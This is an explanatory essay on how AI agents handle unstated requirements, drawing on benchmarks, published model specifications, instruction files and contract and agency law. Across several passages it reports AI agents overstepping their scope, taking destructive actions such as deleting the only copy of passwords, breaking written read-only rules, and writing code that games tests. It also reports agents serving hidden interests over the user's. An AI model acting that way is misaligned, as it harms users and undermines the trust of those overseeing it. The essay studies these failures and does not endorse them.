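An agent that misses an unstated requirement may still finish the job properly once the user mentions it. *π-Bench* (2026) scores how agents handle unstated requirements separately from the quality of the finished work. It follows five simulated users, among them a pharmacist and a law trainee, through 20 work sessions each. Every session starts with a short request that leaves some requirements unstated. The agent gets credit for a requirement if it meets it unprompted or asks about it. If it does neither, the simulated user eventually supplies the information. A separate checklist grades the finished work.

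Nine models earned credit for between 43.1 and 67.0 per cent of the hidden requirements and met between 52.1 and 67.6 per cent of the checklist. Kimi K2.5 had the lowest score on hidden requirements but met 61.6 per cent of the checklist, a mid-range result. It could do the work once the user had spelled out what she wanted. The gap between the two scores was widest when agents prepared legal matters for handover, where they met 84.1 per cent of the checklist but dealt with only 38.1 per cent of the hidden requirements. They drafted the documents but left the user to raise missing materials, obstacles and follow-up work.

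Earlier sessions helped models meet hidden requirements. When models did only the last task in a related series, without the earlier sessions, their score on hidden requirements fell by an average of 9.5 percentage points, while their checklist score fell by 2.5. Courts similarly use a course of dealing, the pattern of the parties' earlier transactions, to infer what a contract left unstated.

The scoring gives an agent as much credit for asking about a point as for getting it right without asking, so an agent that asked about everything would score well, though it would often waste the user's time. GPT-5.4 scored highest on hidden requirements, but it also simulated the users and graded the open-ended work. Expert reviewers and other models disagreed with fewer than 4 per cent of the judgments they audited, so serious bias in its favour is unlikely.

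### Will the next model infer the same things?

People can rely on a trade usage because it is regular, but a model's inferences may not be. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *What Prompts Don't Say*, found that language models met 41.1 per cent of unstated requirements by default. But prompts that left requirements out were twice as likely to give worse results after a change of model or wording, and accuracy sometimes fell by more than 20 per cent. An owner whose export has always come out right may therefore get a wrong one from the same instruction after the model changes. Stating every requirement didn't reliably solve the problem, because the models could follow only so many instructions at once and some requirements conflicted.

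Newer models don't always infer more. GPT-5 passed 44.9 per cent of the phone scenarios, GPT-5.1 only 20.5 per cent and GPT-5.2 33.7 per cent. All three came onto the market within months of each other, so a user who upgraded promptly could have found that the new model no longer inferred things she had come to expect. Part of GPT-5.1's drop may be a quirk of the test, but the confidence intervals for GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 are far apart.

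The newest OpenAI and Anthropic models in these tests are GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, from early 2026. Both companies have since released stronger models, which may well score higher, particularly on reading long documents. Arbel and Hoffman kept using the models they had started with because a newer one might have seen the contracts in training or found discussion of the study online, so anyone who repeats the experiment with a later model will need new contracts.

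### Code that passes its tests

In software, we can directly measure what a user loses when an agent meets only the stated check. SWE-bench Verified is a set of real problems from open-source projects, and automated tests decide whether a model's solution counts. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that METR asked four developers who maintain three of these projects to review 296 AI-written contributions. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* adds that the reviewers also saw human-written code, without knowing which was which.

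METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI contributions that passed the tests. That figure accounts for inconsistency in the maintainers' decisions, which METR estimated from how they judged human-written code.

A summary on the news site daily.dev groups the reasons for rejection into poor code quality, damage to other parts of the program, and failure to do the main job. Only the first two breach an unstated standard, since any customer expects a competent programmer to write clean code and leave the checkout working without being told. A contribution that doesn't fix the reported problem has failed at the express task, and the tests missed it. The Decoder reports that many of the rejections were for functional errors of this kind rather than style. The 50 per cent figure therefore overstates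 how often the agents failed by ignoring unwritten standards, but it is a fair measure of how often work that passes the tests has problems they don't catch.

The result has other limits. The agents date from mid-2024 to late 2025. They had one attempt each, whereas a human contributor would read the maintainer's comments and try again. METR doesn't claim to have found a fundamental limit on what agents can do. Faults in a first version also matter less when they are easy to fix, provided somebody finds them.

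OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to check one particular change, so the tests can also reject a different solution that works equally well. A contributor and a maintainer can sort this out in conversation. The shop owner can't read the code and has no maintainer to read it for her, so when the agent reports that the tests pass, she will accept the contributions that METR's reviewers would have sent back.

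## Can background standards be written down for AI agents?

Users tend to leave the same things out of their instructions, so it makes sense to write those things down once, where an agent will read them before every job. Model developers do this for all their users. People who run software projects do it for the agents that work on their code, and some agents also keep notes of what a user told them last time. These texts have gaps too, for the same reasons that contracts do.

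### Which rules can users change?

OpenAI publishes the Model Spec, a description of how it wants its models to behave, and released the current version on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions, so they need good judgment in "situations their instructions don't explicitly address". The new version names five underlying values, one of which is care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes following relevant professional norms and doing work that people can rely on. These resemble the contract law standards of trade usage and reasonable skill.

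The Spec ranks rules and instructions by authority, in what OpenAI calls a chain of command. OpenAI (2025) set out five levels in the version of October 2025. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the old and new texts and found them similar in philosophy and practice. The levels correspond fairly well to the kinds of rule in contract law:

| Level | Who can set the rule aside | Nearest equivalent in contract law |
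|---|---|---|
| Root | Nobody | Mandatory rule |
| System | OpenAI only | Mandatory rule that the legislature can vary |
| Developer | A business that builds a product on the model | Default for the business, mandatory for its customers |
| User | The business or the user, in explicit words | Default that the parties must expressly exclude |
| Guideline | The business or the user, even by implication | Default that context or custom can displace |

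Root rules are mostly prohibitions, such as the one on helping anyone make weapons of mass destruction. At the other end are guidelines, which a user can set aside implicitly, as when asking the model to talk like a realistic pirate overrides the guideline against swearing. Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that these "shouldn't quietly drift based on vibes", so a user who wants a different factual stance has to ask for it. The European directive on digital content protects consumers similarly, because a trader can supply less than the objective requirements only if the consumer expressly accepts it.

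The comparison is weaker because the fixed rules protect different people. A minimum wage protects the weaker party to the deal, whereas OpenAI's root rules mostly protect third parties and OpenAI's own control over the model. OpenAI also writes the rules alone, and users accept them by using the product.

### Intent, scope and side effects

In the 2025 text, OpenAI told its models to consider an instruction's intent as well as its wording, but not to pursue goals in ways that the instruction neither states nor logically requires. For example, a model may help a user who has fallen out with a colleague decide what to write, but it must never message the colleague itself. This rule is close to the English courts' test of necessity, and it would forbid emailing the shop's orders to the accountant.

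OpenAI also told models to assume that a user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would want, and to avoid trivial questions. That is a majoritarian default, and like other such defaults it serves people with unusual wishes less well. When an agent is acting and the user's aims are unclear, it should minimise the expected irreversible harm from a misunderstanding. The calculation about when to ask a question gives much the same result, because irreversible mistakes have a high L.

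For longer jobs, the agent and the user need to agree on a scope: the goals the agent may pursue, the side effects the user accepts, and when the agent must stop and ask. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* compares this to a consultant's scope of work. The product's design can set the scope, as when a user switches on automatic changes in a coding tool. Otherwise the model can propose one. In OpenAI's example, a user asks for a business trip to London, and the model lists the bookings it plans to make, suggests a $4,000 limit and a 24-hour deadline, and waits for approval. It must then stay within the scope even if going further would help the user. OpenAI recognised that a very narrow scope is also risky, because people who have to confirm every small step get used to clicking "yes".

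Within the scope, agents should choose reversible actions where they can, make backups, and report what they have done. If a user asks to delete old promotional emails, the model should offer to archive them instead. This was a root rule in 2025, but Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the new version puts it at user level. In contract terms, OpenAI has turned a mandatory rule into a default. The shop owner can now tell an agent to delete test files without making a backup, which is reasonable if she alone could lose by it. She should have less freedom when the side effects fall on her customers, whose protection has to come from other rules.

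OpenAI compares the Spec to a constitution with its case law, because general principles need worked examples to settle hard cases. The examples must themselves be hard, though. Mowshowitz complains that in many of the new ones, several considerations all support the same answer, so neither a model nor a reader learns what to do when considerations conflict.

### Claude's constitution

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) does a similar job for its Claude models. Willison (2026) put its length at more than 35,000 tokens, the fragments of words that models read. Anthropic wrote it mainly for Claude, whereas OpenAI wrote the Spec mainly for people. Anthropic also treats the constitution as the final authority on how Claude should behave. It relies more on judgment and less on specific rules, but a short list of hard constraints, such as never helping to create weapons that could cause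 mass casualties, applies whatever anyone instructs. Businesses that build products on Claude can restrict or widen what it does for their customers, but they can't turn it against those customers' basic interests. British law similarly lets a seller exclude its duties of quality when it sells to another business but not when it sells to a consumer.

The constitution divides what a person wants from a request into several parts. The immediate desire is the outcome the person asks for, which Claude should read neither too literally nor too liberally. Someone who asks for a word that means "happy" probably wants a few options, so giving a single word is too literal. Someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay probably doesn't want a new argument, so rewriting the content is too liberal. The final goal is the reason behind the request. A programmer who asks Claude to fix one bug wants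 the whole program to work, so Claude should mention other bugs it notices (the duty to warn) but need not fix them (the limit on uninvited work).

Background standards lie behind both. A person might not mention them even when asked to list her aims, such as keeping the answer in the programming language she is already using. They resemble terms that pass the officious bystander test, since she would say "of course" if someone else raised them. For the export button, they include leaving the checkout alone. Anthropic applies the same kind of reasoning to tests. If Claude can't find a proper way to make a program pass its tests, it should tell the user instead of writing code that only satisfies the tests, so it shouldn't pad a file with blank rows.

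These categories describe the owner's wishes well, but they settle few of the hard questions. Whether cancelled orders belong in the file depends on the shop, so an agent that has learned to look for background standards still has to find out what that shop's standards are.

### How well do models follow the Spec?

*Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) tested OpenAI's models on 596 short conversations, each written to check one of 225 points in OpenAI's Model Spec. An automated grader, GPT-5 Thinking, scored every answer five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and an answer counted as compliant if its median score was 6 or 7. GPT-4o complied in 72 per cent of conversations, o3 in 80 per cent, GPT-5 Thinking in 89 per cent and GPT-5.4 Thinking in 87 per cent.

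Some of the improvement exists only because OpenAI trained the older models before it wrote parts of the current rules. GPT-5 Thinking was also the grader, and it got the best score. People had reviewed the grading instructions and checked them against sample answers, which limits any bias towards its own answers but doesn't exclude it. The scores count every conversation equally, so they don't show how often a model fails in ordinary use.

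A bigger limitation is that the published test covers only text conversations. OpenAI tests agents separately and internally, so the published test gives no evidence about whether a model stays within its scope while changing files. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because it did so badly at staying within scope. According to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*, OpenAI accepts that its current models don't yet fully reflect the new Spec. OpenAI usually aims to write the Spec up to three months ahead of its models' behaviour, so it is partly a target.

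### Repository instruction files

The developer of a general model can't know that one shop's accountant works in Berlin, but the people who run a project can put such facts in a repository instruction file. Some write the file by hand, and others use a coding agent command that examines the code and drafts it. *Evaluating AGENTS.md* (Gloaguen, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 public projects have such a file. It usually covers how to build and test the software, which tools to use and what conventions to follow. Agents generally load the main file at the start of each session, and may load others when they work in the folders containing them.

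A file of this kind is not a message from the user, so the agent needs another reason to follow it. In the 2025 Spec, OpenAI gave no authority of its own to text that an agent finds in files and on web pages, because a stranger may have planted instructions there. It made an exception for AGENTS.md, because a user who asks a coding agent for a new feature implicitly wants it to follow the project's rules. OpenAI also considered an AGENTS.md in the project's current folder more trustworthy than a stray text file among the user's downloads. Similarly, when a contract refers to a separate document of standing terms, those terms bind the parties because the parties adopted them.

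When instructions conflict, the AGENTS.md convention gives priority to the user's own prompt, then to the file closest to the code that the agent is editing. This resembles the Uniform Commercial Code, which puts express terms before custom. But an order of priority works only if the agent applies it, and Anthropic has warned users of its coding agent that Claude may choose arbitrarily between contradictory instruction files. It is therefore safer for projects to remove contradictions than to rely on the convention.

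The convention doesn't show whether the user knew she was overriding something. If her prompt and the file require different date formats, the agent may follow her prompt. But she may never have opened the file, and the rule may exist because another program reads the exports, so it is still worth asking her or clearly noting the conflict in the agent's report.

### What an agent remembers

Some agents also have persistent memory, which is a set of notes they keep between sessions. If the owner asked for semicolons in her last three exports, the agent can record the preference and use semicolons in the fourth without being told. Newsroom America reports that the new Spec treats memories as evidence of what people intend and prefer. Courts use a course of dealing in the same way, and a clear new instruction overrides either.

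Both parties to a course of dealing took part in it, but an agent's memory is its own summary, which the owner may never read and which may be wrong. One of the Spec's new examples contains a partial remedy. According to Infobae, a model helping someone compare job offers may use priorities the person mentioned earlier, such as predictable hours, if it states those assumptions and lets the person correct them. An agent could do this with one line in its report, such as "I used semicolons, as in your earlier exports."

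An agent may also struggle to tell how much a correction covers. The owner may say "leave out the phone numbers" because this month's file is going to a courier. If the agent saves that as a permanent rule, next month's file for her own staff will lack the numbers they need. Under the Code, a course of dealing is a sequence of conduct, so one occasion does not establish one. An agent should be similarly slow to generalise from one correction unless the owner has worded it as a rule.

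The agent must also record who made the correction. Suppose the shop's part-time programmer once told the agent to keep the database's column names, such as "cust_nm". That is a dealing with the programmer, so the agent shouldn't apply it to a file the owner will send to customers.

### Do instruction files improve the work?

Gloaguen and colleagues ran the most direct test. They collected 138 tasks from 12 recent Python projects whose developers had written instruction files, and added 300 tasks from SWE-bench Lite, whose projects had none. They tested four combinations of agent and model: Claude Code with Sonnet 4.5, Codex with GPT-5.2, Codex with GPT-5.1 mini, and Qwen Code with a Qwen model. Each combination attempted every task once with no instruction file and once with a model-generated one. It also attempted the 138 new tasks once with the developers' own file. A task counted as solved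 if the resulting code passed all the task's tests.

The files made little difference to success rates. Generated files lowered the average rate by 0.5 per cent on SWE-bench Lite and by 2 per cent on the new tasks, while the developers' files raised it by 2.4 per cent. All these changes were small enough to be chance, but the developers' files did significantly better, in the statistical sense, than the generated ones. Gloaguen and colleagues put that difference at 7 per cent in one place, though their separate comparisons with no file imply a little over 4 per cent.

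Both kinds of file raised the cost of running the agents by roughly a fifth on average. With Sonnet 4.5, for example, a new task cost $1.15 without a file and $1.30 with the developers' file. The agents ran more tests and read and searched more files. GPT-5.2 also did about 20 per cent more reasoning with the developers' files. Overviews of the codebase, which 8 of the 12 developers' files contained, didn't help agents find the relevant code any sooner.

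The agents did follow specific instructions. They used uv, a Python package manager, about 1.6 times per task when the file mentioned it and fewer than 0.01 times when it didn't. Part of that gap may exist because projects that mention uv are the ones that use it. But agents also used a project's special tools more often on the same task with the file than without it.

This result is weaker evidence about unstated standards than it first appears. Many of the original task descriptions were too vague to test, so a model rewrote them in six standard sections, including the expected behaviour and a specification. The rewritten descriptions averaged 212 words, compared with the shop owner's eleven. The experiment therefore measured whether standing instructions help when the task description is already nearly complete. The tests checked that the code did what the description asked and didn't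 break features covered by the project's existing tests. Agents got no credit for using the project's usual date library or writing code that the next programmer can follow. Gloaguen and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure security or code efficiency, and that instruction files may help more with programming languages that models know less well than Python.

Another study found that the files saved time and tokens for Codex agents. *Do Context Files Help Coding Agents?* (2026) points out that this study did not control for how the agent received the file. An agent that always has the full text in its context may behave differently from one that gets a hint about where to look.

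A rule in a file can still be cheap, because its author writes it only once. Suppose a sentence takes £1 of the owner's time and applies to 50 later jobs, which works out at 2p a job. If it prevents a £6 correction once in a hundred jobs, it saves an average of 6p a job. A description of folders that the agent would have found anyway saves nothing and adds to the cost of every job. The researchers likewise advise leaving out generated files for now and writing down only what the project's documentation doesn't already cover, such as unusual conventions.

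### What the files leave out

*Agent READMEs* (Chatlatanagulchai et al., 2025) surveyed more than 2,000 instruction files. Roughly 70 per cent of the files whose contents were classified gave implementation details, and more than 60 per cent gave commands for building and running the software. Only about one in seven covered security, and about as few covered performance. Developers maintained the files mostly through frequent small additions.

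A file that grows this way will tend to get long and go out of date, because people add rules after mistakes but have no similar reason to remove rules that no longer apply. Length alone did little harm in the tests by Gloaguen and colleagues, where developers' files ranged from 24 to 2,003 words and averaged 641. The experiments in *What Prompts Don't Say* still give some reason for concern about long files, because the models could follow only a limited number of requirements at once. Gloaguen and colleagues used each file as it stood when the task arose, including any outdated lines, but did not measure the effect of those lines separately. Since agents follow specific instructions closely, an old line about a tool the project has abandoned is probably worse than no line.

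A file can also change how often an agent asks questions. In its prompting advice, OpenAI warns that GPT-6.2 Astra may propose a next step and wait for confirmation when the user's intent is unclear, and recommends letting it make reasonable assumptions on longer tasks. Developers who follow this advice should specify which assumptions are reasonable. Otherwise the agent may treat an instruction meant to prevent trivial questions as permission to guess about customers' data.

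### Does a list exclude what it omits?

Under the legal maxim *expressio unius est exclusio alterius*, naming one thing implies the exclusion of others of the same kind. If a lease makes the tenant responsible for repairing the windows and doors, a court may infer that the landlord is responsible for the roof. The Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Marks and Spencer*, noting that the lease provided for refunds of the service charge but not of the rent. A careful list can therefore weaken a claim to anything it leaves out. An AI agent given 40 rules might likewise treat them as its only duties.

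There is only indirect evidence that a partial list of standards makes agents worse on everything the list leaves out. Agents hardly used the tools that a file didn't name, but neglecting a tool is different from neglecting a duty. In the paired tests by Qu and colleagues, GLM-4.6 overstepped only when it lacked the paragraph on what the user had authorised. That shows how much some models rely on written limits, but it doesn't test the effect of a partial list.

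Anthropic describes a related worry about training in its constitution. If Claude were trained to follow a rule that it should always recommend professional help when someone discusses an emotional subject, even when this didn't serve the person, it might conclude that it is the sort of AI that protects itself first, and apply that lesson elsewhere. The argument is plausible, but it concerns habits that a model acquires in training, not a text file that it reads when given a task.

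Researchers could test the effect directly by giving an agent the export task with no file, with a file that contains only formatting rules, and with the same file plus one line on privacy. They would then check whether strangers could download the orders. If the agent protected the link less often with the formatting rules than with no file, the written rules would be crowding out the unwritten standard.

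Agents shouldn't assume that a standard missing from an instruction file was left out on purpose. Lawyers can reasonably infer that about a lease, because professional drafters tried to cover the subject. People rarely try to make an instruction file complete. Most lines are there because an agent once got something wrong or because the project does something unusual. The more obvious a standard is, the less likely anyone is to write it down, so a missing standard is often one that people take for granted.

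### A file about dates

Suppose the shop's instruction file has two lines about exports: "Write dates as 2025-12-31" and "Use the date the customer placed the order." It has no line about who may download the exported file.

The two lines are express terms that settle the questions they address. The agent no longer has to ask whether an order that a customer placed in December and paid for in January belongs to 2025. The lines also exclude other date formats, even one that the agent has seen in most other projects. Even a lawyer who took the maxim seriously would exclude nothing more, because the maxim applies only to things of the same kind, and a rule about who can see customers' addresses is not a date format. The duty to protect the addresses comes with the work, as in *Irwin*.

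The harder case is a project whose older exports already use links that work without signing in. The file has no rule on sign-in for exports, and the agent's memory may contain three earlier jobs in which nobody complained. An agent that treats the existing code and those jobs as a course of dealing will build another open link. But the customers weren't part of those dealings, and the owner's silence probably means that she has never tried the link while signed out. The agent should require sign-in for the new download and tell her about the old links.

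The owner's programmer can make this more reliable by adding "Only signed-in staff may download exports." A specific line should work better than a general one about good practice, since the agents in the tests responded to named tools and commands. He could also write that the rules add to ordinary security and privacy practice and don't replace it, so that an agent has no excuse for reading the list as complete. Neither line guarantees compliance, since Kimi K3 sometimes broke a written rule about read-only files. A test that requests the file without signing in, and fails if the file arrives, would catch an agent that ignored both lines, but only on the route it tries.

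## Who answers when an AI agent's work falls below the standard?

Suppose the new export goes live with a download link that works without signing in, and a stranger copies the names and addresses of the shop's customers. Nobody can sue the agent, because an AI system has no legal personality, the status that allows a person or a company to own property, make contracts and be sued. *AI and the Law* (2025), by the Law Commission, which reviews the law of England and Wales, explains this and considers whether AI systems should be given that status. The law already grants it to companies and, in a form, to a river in New Zealand. If an AI system had it, injured people would have somebody to sue, but the system would need money of its own to pay them, and its developer might use it to avoid liability. The Commission wasn't convinced that any current system was advanced enough.

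For now, anyone who wants compensation has to find a person or a company that owed them a duty and broke it.

### The people around the agent

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a panel of lawyers and academics led by a senior judge, Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how English private law deals with accidental harm from AI. It doesn't bind courts, though the taskforce says English judges have adopted its earlier statements. Whittaker (2026), who belonged to the expert group that supported the drafters, summarises the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*. The taskforce concluded that existing law can deal with such harm. If the parties have a contract, its terms will generally decide who bears the loss. Otherwise, the main route to compensation is a claim in negligence, for carelessly causing foreseeable harm.

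The owner is in the strongest position if she hired a web design firm that used an agent. The firm itself promised her reasonable care and skill, so it can't answer her complaint by saying that software did the work. The same would be true if it had passed the job to a freelancer.

Her customers have no contract with the firm, so different rules apply to them. If a human employee had carelessly left the link open, the firm would be vicariously liable, meaning liable for the employee's wrong even if it did nothing wrong itself. The taskforce thinks nobody can be vicariously liable for an AI system, because the system isn't a person and commits no wrong. A customer who sued the firm would have to show that a human there was careless, for example by releasing the code without testing it. Some duties avoid this problem because whoever owes them can't pass them on. An NHS trust owes its patients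 such a duty, so according to Whittaker it can't escape liability by blaming the developer for a defect in an AI tool.

If the owner runs the agent herself, she takes the place of the careless employer. Whittaker reports that a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, as is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The company that made the underlying general-purpose model is usually not liable for uses that it couldn't foresee. Pinsent Masons, a law firm, reports the taskforce's view that a developer is more likely to be liable the more its system can do without human input. An agent that works overnight on a live shop acts with less human input than a program that suggests the next line of code, so on this view its developer is more likely to be liable.

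Nobody will be liable for some of the harm that AI causes. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures a baby for reasons nobody can work out, though its makers tested it thoroughly and designed it to avoid people. A court could well find that the makers should have foreseen a risk of such an injury, since the exact way it happens doesn't have to be foreseeable. But if everyone involved took all reasonable precautions, nobody was negligent. The Commission adds that plenty of harm caused by humans goes uncompensated for the same reason. British law makes producers of defective products liable without fault, but at present only if the product is tangible, so the rule would cover the robot but not the export button. The Commission plans to review the rule.

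### The chatbot at Air Canada

In the best-known decision about a business and its AI, Jake Moffatt sought a refund from Air Canada. Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt asked the chatbot on the airline's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that a passenger who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but it linked to a page that said the opposite. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets and applied for the reduction within a week. Air Canada refused, although one of its representatives admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

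In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims decision from British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal member, Christopher Rivers, took this to mean that the chatbot was "a separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions", and called it "a remarkable submission". He found that the airline was responsible for everything on its website, including the chatbot, and that Moffatt had no reason to check one part of the site against another. He awarded $650.88 in damages.

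Lawyers cite this case more often than it deserves. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list of private lawyers, Hedley (2024) called it a low-level decision with a rather superficial analysis. Air Canada relied on the terms of its tariff but never produced them, so Rivers didn't have to decide whether a well-drafted clause would have protected the airline. The airline also gave no information about how its chatbot worked. Rivers found that it had failed to take reasonable care without any evidence of how it had tested the chatbot, which comes close to treating a wrong answer as proof of carelessness.

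Legal Futures' *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* reports the taskforce's similar view that a business will generally be liable if it holds out a chatbot as communicating on its behalf, though no English court has yet decided the point. If the shop owner lets an agent answer customers' emails and it promises one of them a refund, she should expect to be liable, as Air Canada was.

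The case is less helpful on unstated standards because Moffatt complained about something the chatbot had told them. A complaint that an agent left something out, such as a sign-in check, must rest on a duty from another source, usually a contract.

### "As is"

If an owner runs the agent herself, the relevant contract is between her and the AI provider. Like most software companies, AI providers commonly supply their products "as is" and limit what they will pay if something goes wrong, often to an amount based on the customer's recent fees.

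Section 2-316 of the Uniform Commercial Code lets American sellers exclude the implied warranties of quality and fitness for a particular purpose. A written exclusion of the quality warranty must mention merchantability and be conspicuous, and an exclusion of the fitness warranty must be written and conspicuous. Words such as "as is" normally remove both. An express promise is harder to take back, because a disclaimer has no effect to the extent that it can't reasonably be read together with the promise. If a provider's contract states that its agent always runs a project's tests before finishing, "as is" won't easily cancel that statement. But these rules cover only goods, and an online service doesn't fit that category easily, so a provider may have had no implied warranty of quality to exclude.

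In Britain the shop owner doesn't get a consumer's protection because she is buying for her business, so the provider can limit its liability to her if the limit is reasonable. She could argue that the limit is unreasonable because she had no chance to negotiate, but she would have to go to court to find out whether she is right.

Suppose the open link costs her £8,000 in legal advice, letters to customers and compensation, and she has paid the provider £240 over the past year. If the provider's terms limit its liability to a year's fees, she recovers at most £240 and bears the other £7,760. If a web design firm had built the export, she could claim the whole £8,000 from it, unless its own terms validly limited its liability. The firm could then recover only a year's fees from the provider.

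Providers have a reasonable case for these limits. A company that charges £20 a month doesn't know whether the agent will work on a candle shop's records or a hospital's, and without limits it would have to charge the candle shop for the hospital's risk. But the limits also remove the incentive to prevent mistakes from the party best able to prevent them. A penalty default would therefore put the loss on the provider. As a compromise, a provider could promise a procedure, such as having the agent test any new download route while signed out and report the result. This would cost far less than a guarantee against leaks, and the owner could tell whether the provider had kept the promise.

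### What an agent may assume

Agency law fills gaps in an instruction with implied authority. Under section 2.01 of the Restatement (Third) of Agency, an agent has actual authority to do what it reasonably believes the principal (the person it acts for) wants, based on what the principal has communicated. Section 2.02 extends this to acts the instructions imply and acts necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them.

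Riedl and Desai illustrate this implied authority with a document that has to go by overnight mail. If the principal doesn't name a courier, the agent may choose one. Suppose the principal sets a $100 limit and a 10 a.m. deadline, and the agent pays a private courier $95 although the post office charges $75. The agent is probably within its authority if the post has been unreliable lately. If it pays $150, it has exceeded its authority and owes the principal the extra $50.

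They consider alignment training the nearest equivalent for AI. In this training, developers mostly teach language models to be helpful, honest and harmless, which also makes the models better at inferring what a request leaves unstated.

Alignment training only partly matches implied authority. Implied authority comes from what a particular principal has made known to a particular agent, whereas alignment training gives a model general habits before any user instructs it. Riedl and Desai give an example. A user asks for a record player for under $500, and the agent finds two identical ones. It buys the more expensive one because that seller opposes animal cruelty, a cause its training taught it to favour. The user never authorised anyone to spend her money on that cause, however admirable it may be. Software also can't repay the $50, and the other sanctions on human agents don't apply to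 it.

Riedl and Desai were also fairly confident that alignment training would make agents with harmless tasks increasingly unlikely to do obvious harm. The agent that deleted the only copy of the passwords while tidying a folder is evidence against that.

Their criticism of computer science is stronger than the comparison. In law, an agent must act for the principal's benefit and may not profit secretly from its position. Because of this duty of loyalty, the principal doesn't have to list every way the agent might favour itself. Developers' notion of helpfulness doesn't include this duty. A company that deploys an agent can give it hidden instructions that rank above the user's, so an agent sent to buy a printer could favour one seller. Similarly, the shop owner's agent might store her exports with its maker's paid storage service when her existing server would have done. She may never ask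 why, because the file is fine and the test passes.

Computer science has tended to consider only the agent and the person who instructs it, while agency law also protects the people the agent deals with. A seller can hold a human agent to the contract if the agent conceals that they represent someone else, and can sue for the loss if the agent claims authority they don't have. A seller can't do either with a software agent, so Riedl and Desai want developers to treat disclosing whom an agent represents as part of honesty. They point to bots that book restaurant tables to resell, which leave the restaurant with an empty table and nobody to charge. They expect card checks and bank refunds to catch many bad purchases, which is plausible, but a bank can't reverse other harms, such as a leak of customers' addresses.

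### Compared with whom?

To decide whether a programmer used reasonable care and skill, a court compares them with an ordinary competent programmer. The Law Commission asks whether a reasonable professional is the right comparison for an AI that is better than a professional at some things and worse at others. In *Artificial intelligence and lawyers' negligence*, Flenley raises the same question about legal work done by AI. Courts have hardly begun to answer it. The English decisions so far, such as *Ayinde v Haringey* (2025), are mostly about lawyers who cited cases that an AI system had made up. The Commission treats those as straightforward because a lawyer can easily check whether a case exists.

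Two faults in the export show why the choice matters. Spreadsheet programs commonly drop the first zero from a phone number such as 07700900123, so the courier can't ring the customer. A human programmer who opened the finished file would see this at once, but an agent that checks only the raw text would not. The export also breaks a tax-rounding rule that appears in one of the shop's forty older reports, which makes it wrong by a few pence an order. An agent could read all forty reports in minutes, but a human with an afternoon for the job wouldn't read them.

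The competent human is the obvious benchmark, because experts can testify about what programmers do and users already know what to expect from them. Under this benchmark, an agent also can't excuse a blind spot by pointing out that other agents share it, so the missing zeros are a failure. But the agent would be excused for overlooking the tax rule, which it could have found with almost no effort.

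The taskforce in effect compares the work with that of a competent person using AI. It treats AI as a professional's tool and asks whether, and how, a reasonable professional of the same rank and specialism would have used it. On this view, a solicitor can be negligent for not telling a client that AI could help review a large volume of documents. The professional must also investigate and test the system, explain to clients at least in broad terms how it works, and check its output for errors. A firm that met this standard would catch the missing zeros because a person opened the file, and would find the tax rule because that person had the agent search the old reports.

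This benchmark suits businesses that sell an agent's work, but it assumes that a professional checks the output. When the owner runs the agent herself, nobody competent does. The benchmark also lets the profession largely set the level of care. A reviewer on Jotwell, a site that reviews legal scholarship, raises the same concern about AI developers in America, where it matters a great deal whether a jury or the profession decides what was reasonable. The reviewer agrees with the scholar Choi that strict liability, which doesn't depend on carelessness, would be better in the near term.

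The most demanding option is to require the best system available. The tugs without radios are the best argument for it, since a cheap and proven device would have kept them out of the storm. If one agent reliably finds open download links and another doesn't, a firm that chooses the worse one exposes its clients to a needless risk. But Oxford Law Blogs' *From Optional to Obligatory* (2024) argues that a better test score isn't enough to make using another system unreasonable, partly because of what the defendant could know at the time. If one agent finds 96 of the 100 faults in a test and another finds 93, that is weak evidence of which would do better on this shop's code, and a firm that has learned the second one's weaknesses may get better work out of it. The leading system also changes every few months, so under this standard a firm could become careless halfway through a job without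 doing anything differently.

Legal Futures' *The evolving standard* reports one of the taskforce's examples, which captures most of the benefit without these problems. A radiologist may have to use a system for detecting tumours if it is effective, improves detection and is available at reasonable cost, but doesn't have to find the best one on the market.

The best benchmark for a business that sells an agent's work is therefore a competent person using AI. The work should never fall below what a competent human would do, so that using an agent doesn't lower what the client can expect. An agent that the owner runs alone should meet the human standard for the whole job, including the checks a programmer would do before handing it over. It should do better than a human where agents ordinarily do, as in reading every file. The owner can fairly expect this, but whether she is compensated when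 the work falls short depends on the provider's terms.

The open link fails all of these tests, since a competent programmer would have tested it by requesting the file while signed out. The owner who hired the web design firm can recover her £8,000 without arguing about benchmarks, but the owner who ran the agent herself may still get only £240.
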